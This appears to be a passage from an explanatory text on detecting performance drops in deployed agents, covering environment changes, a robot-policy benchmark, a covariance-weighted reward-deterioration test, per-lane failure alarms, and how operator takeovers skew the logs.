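The agent's performance can also drop without an update. Suppose roadworks narrow the second lane, and the agent's success rate there falls from 98% to 80%. Its policy hasn't changed, so operators may still predict its actions correctly but be wrong about the results. DISAGREEMENTS would find no differences, because it would be comparing two copies of the same policy. Remeasuring can begin on the date of an update, but nobody may notice a change in the environment until failures increase. The evaluator's simulator may also be out of date.

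*LIBERO-MAX* (2026) measures how much such changes matter for robot policies by running each policy with and without an event that alters the scene partway through. Across 14 policies, between 20.8% and 56.1% of the runs that succeeded without the event failed with it. The policy that lost 56.1% of its successes had the smallest drop in overall success rate, 11 points, because it had succeeded in only 26.1% of runs without the event. Much of what an operator knew about where the agent succeeds can therefore become wrong even when the average drops only slightly.

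Operation logs can reveal a change if someone compares them with earlier results. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, developed a test for a fixed agent that uses only its rewards. It learns from reference runs how much the reward at each step normally varies and how the steps are correlated, then calculates a weighted sum of new rewards, with the weights

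w = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the rewards and 1 is a vector of ones. Steps with noisy rewards get less weight. For example, suppose a run has two independent rewards with variances of 1 and 100, and both drop by 1. The plain total drops by 0.2 of its standard deviation, and the weighted sum by 1.0, so the change is much easier to detect.

To control false alarms when the test is repeated, Greenberg and Mannor draw whole runs at random from the reference data, apply the full series of tests to them, and set the threshold so that only 5% of these simulated series raise an alarm. In a task where an agent balances a pendulum, a test on the average reward missed an increase in the penalty for movement even when it had tripled. The weighted test detected the increase every time, usually within a few runs. It did badly when some rewards fell while heavily weighted ones rose slightly,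 so the researchers recommend running it alongside standard tests.

An operator needs to know which region has changed, so the evaluator should keep a separate count for each. One rule is to raise an alarm when the agent fails in at least five of 50 trips in a lane. An agent with a 98% success rate would set off the alarm in about one of every 300 blocks of 50 trips, and an agent with an 80% success rate would set it off in 98% of blocks. Separate counts also keep the evaluator from concluding that the agent has changed when only the traffic pattern has. If the leftmost lane's share of trips doubled to 50%, the original agent's average success rate would fall from 91% to 84%, but its success rate in each lane would not change, so neither would the right rule for the operator.

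Takeovers leave gaps in these counts. If operators step in just before most failures, the trips that remain in the log will make the agent look more reliable than it is, so the evaluator should also watch for a rise in takeovers. If operators always take over in the leftmost lane, the log will contain no results for the agent there, and the evaluator will need separate test runs, in an updated simulator or on a closed road, to find out whether the agent has improved.
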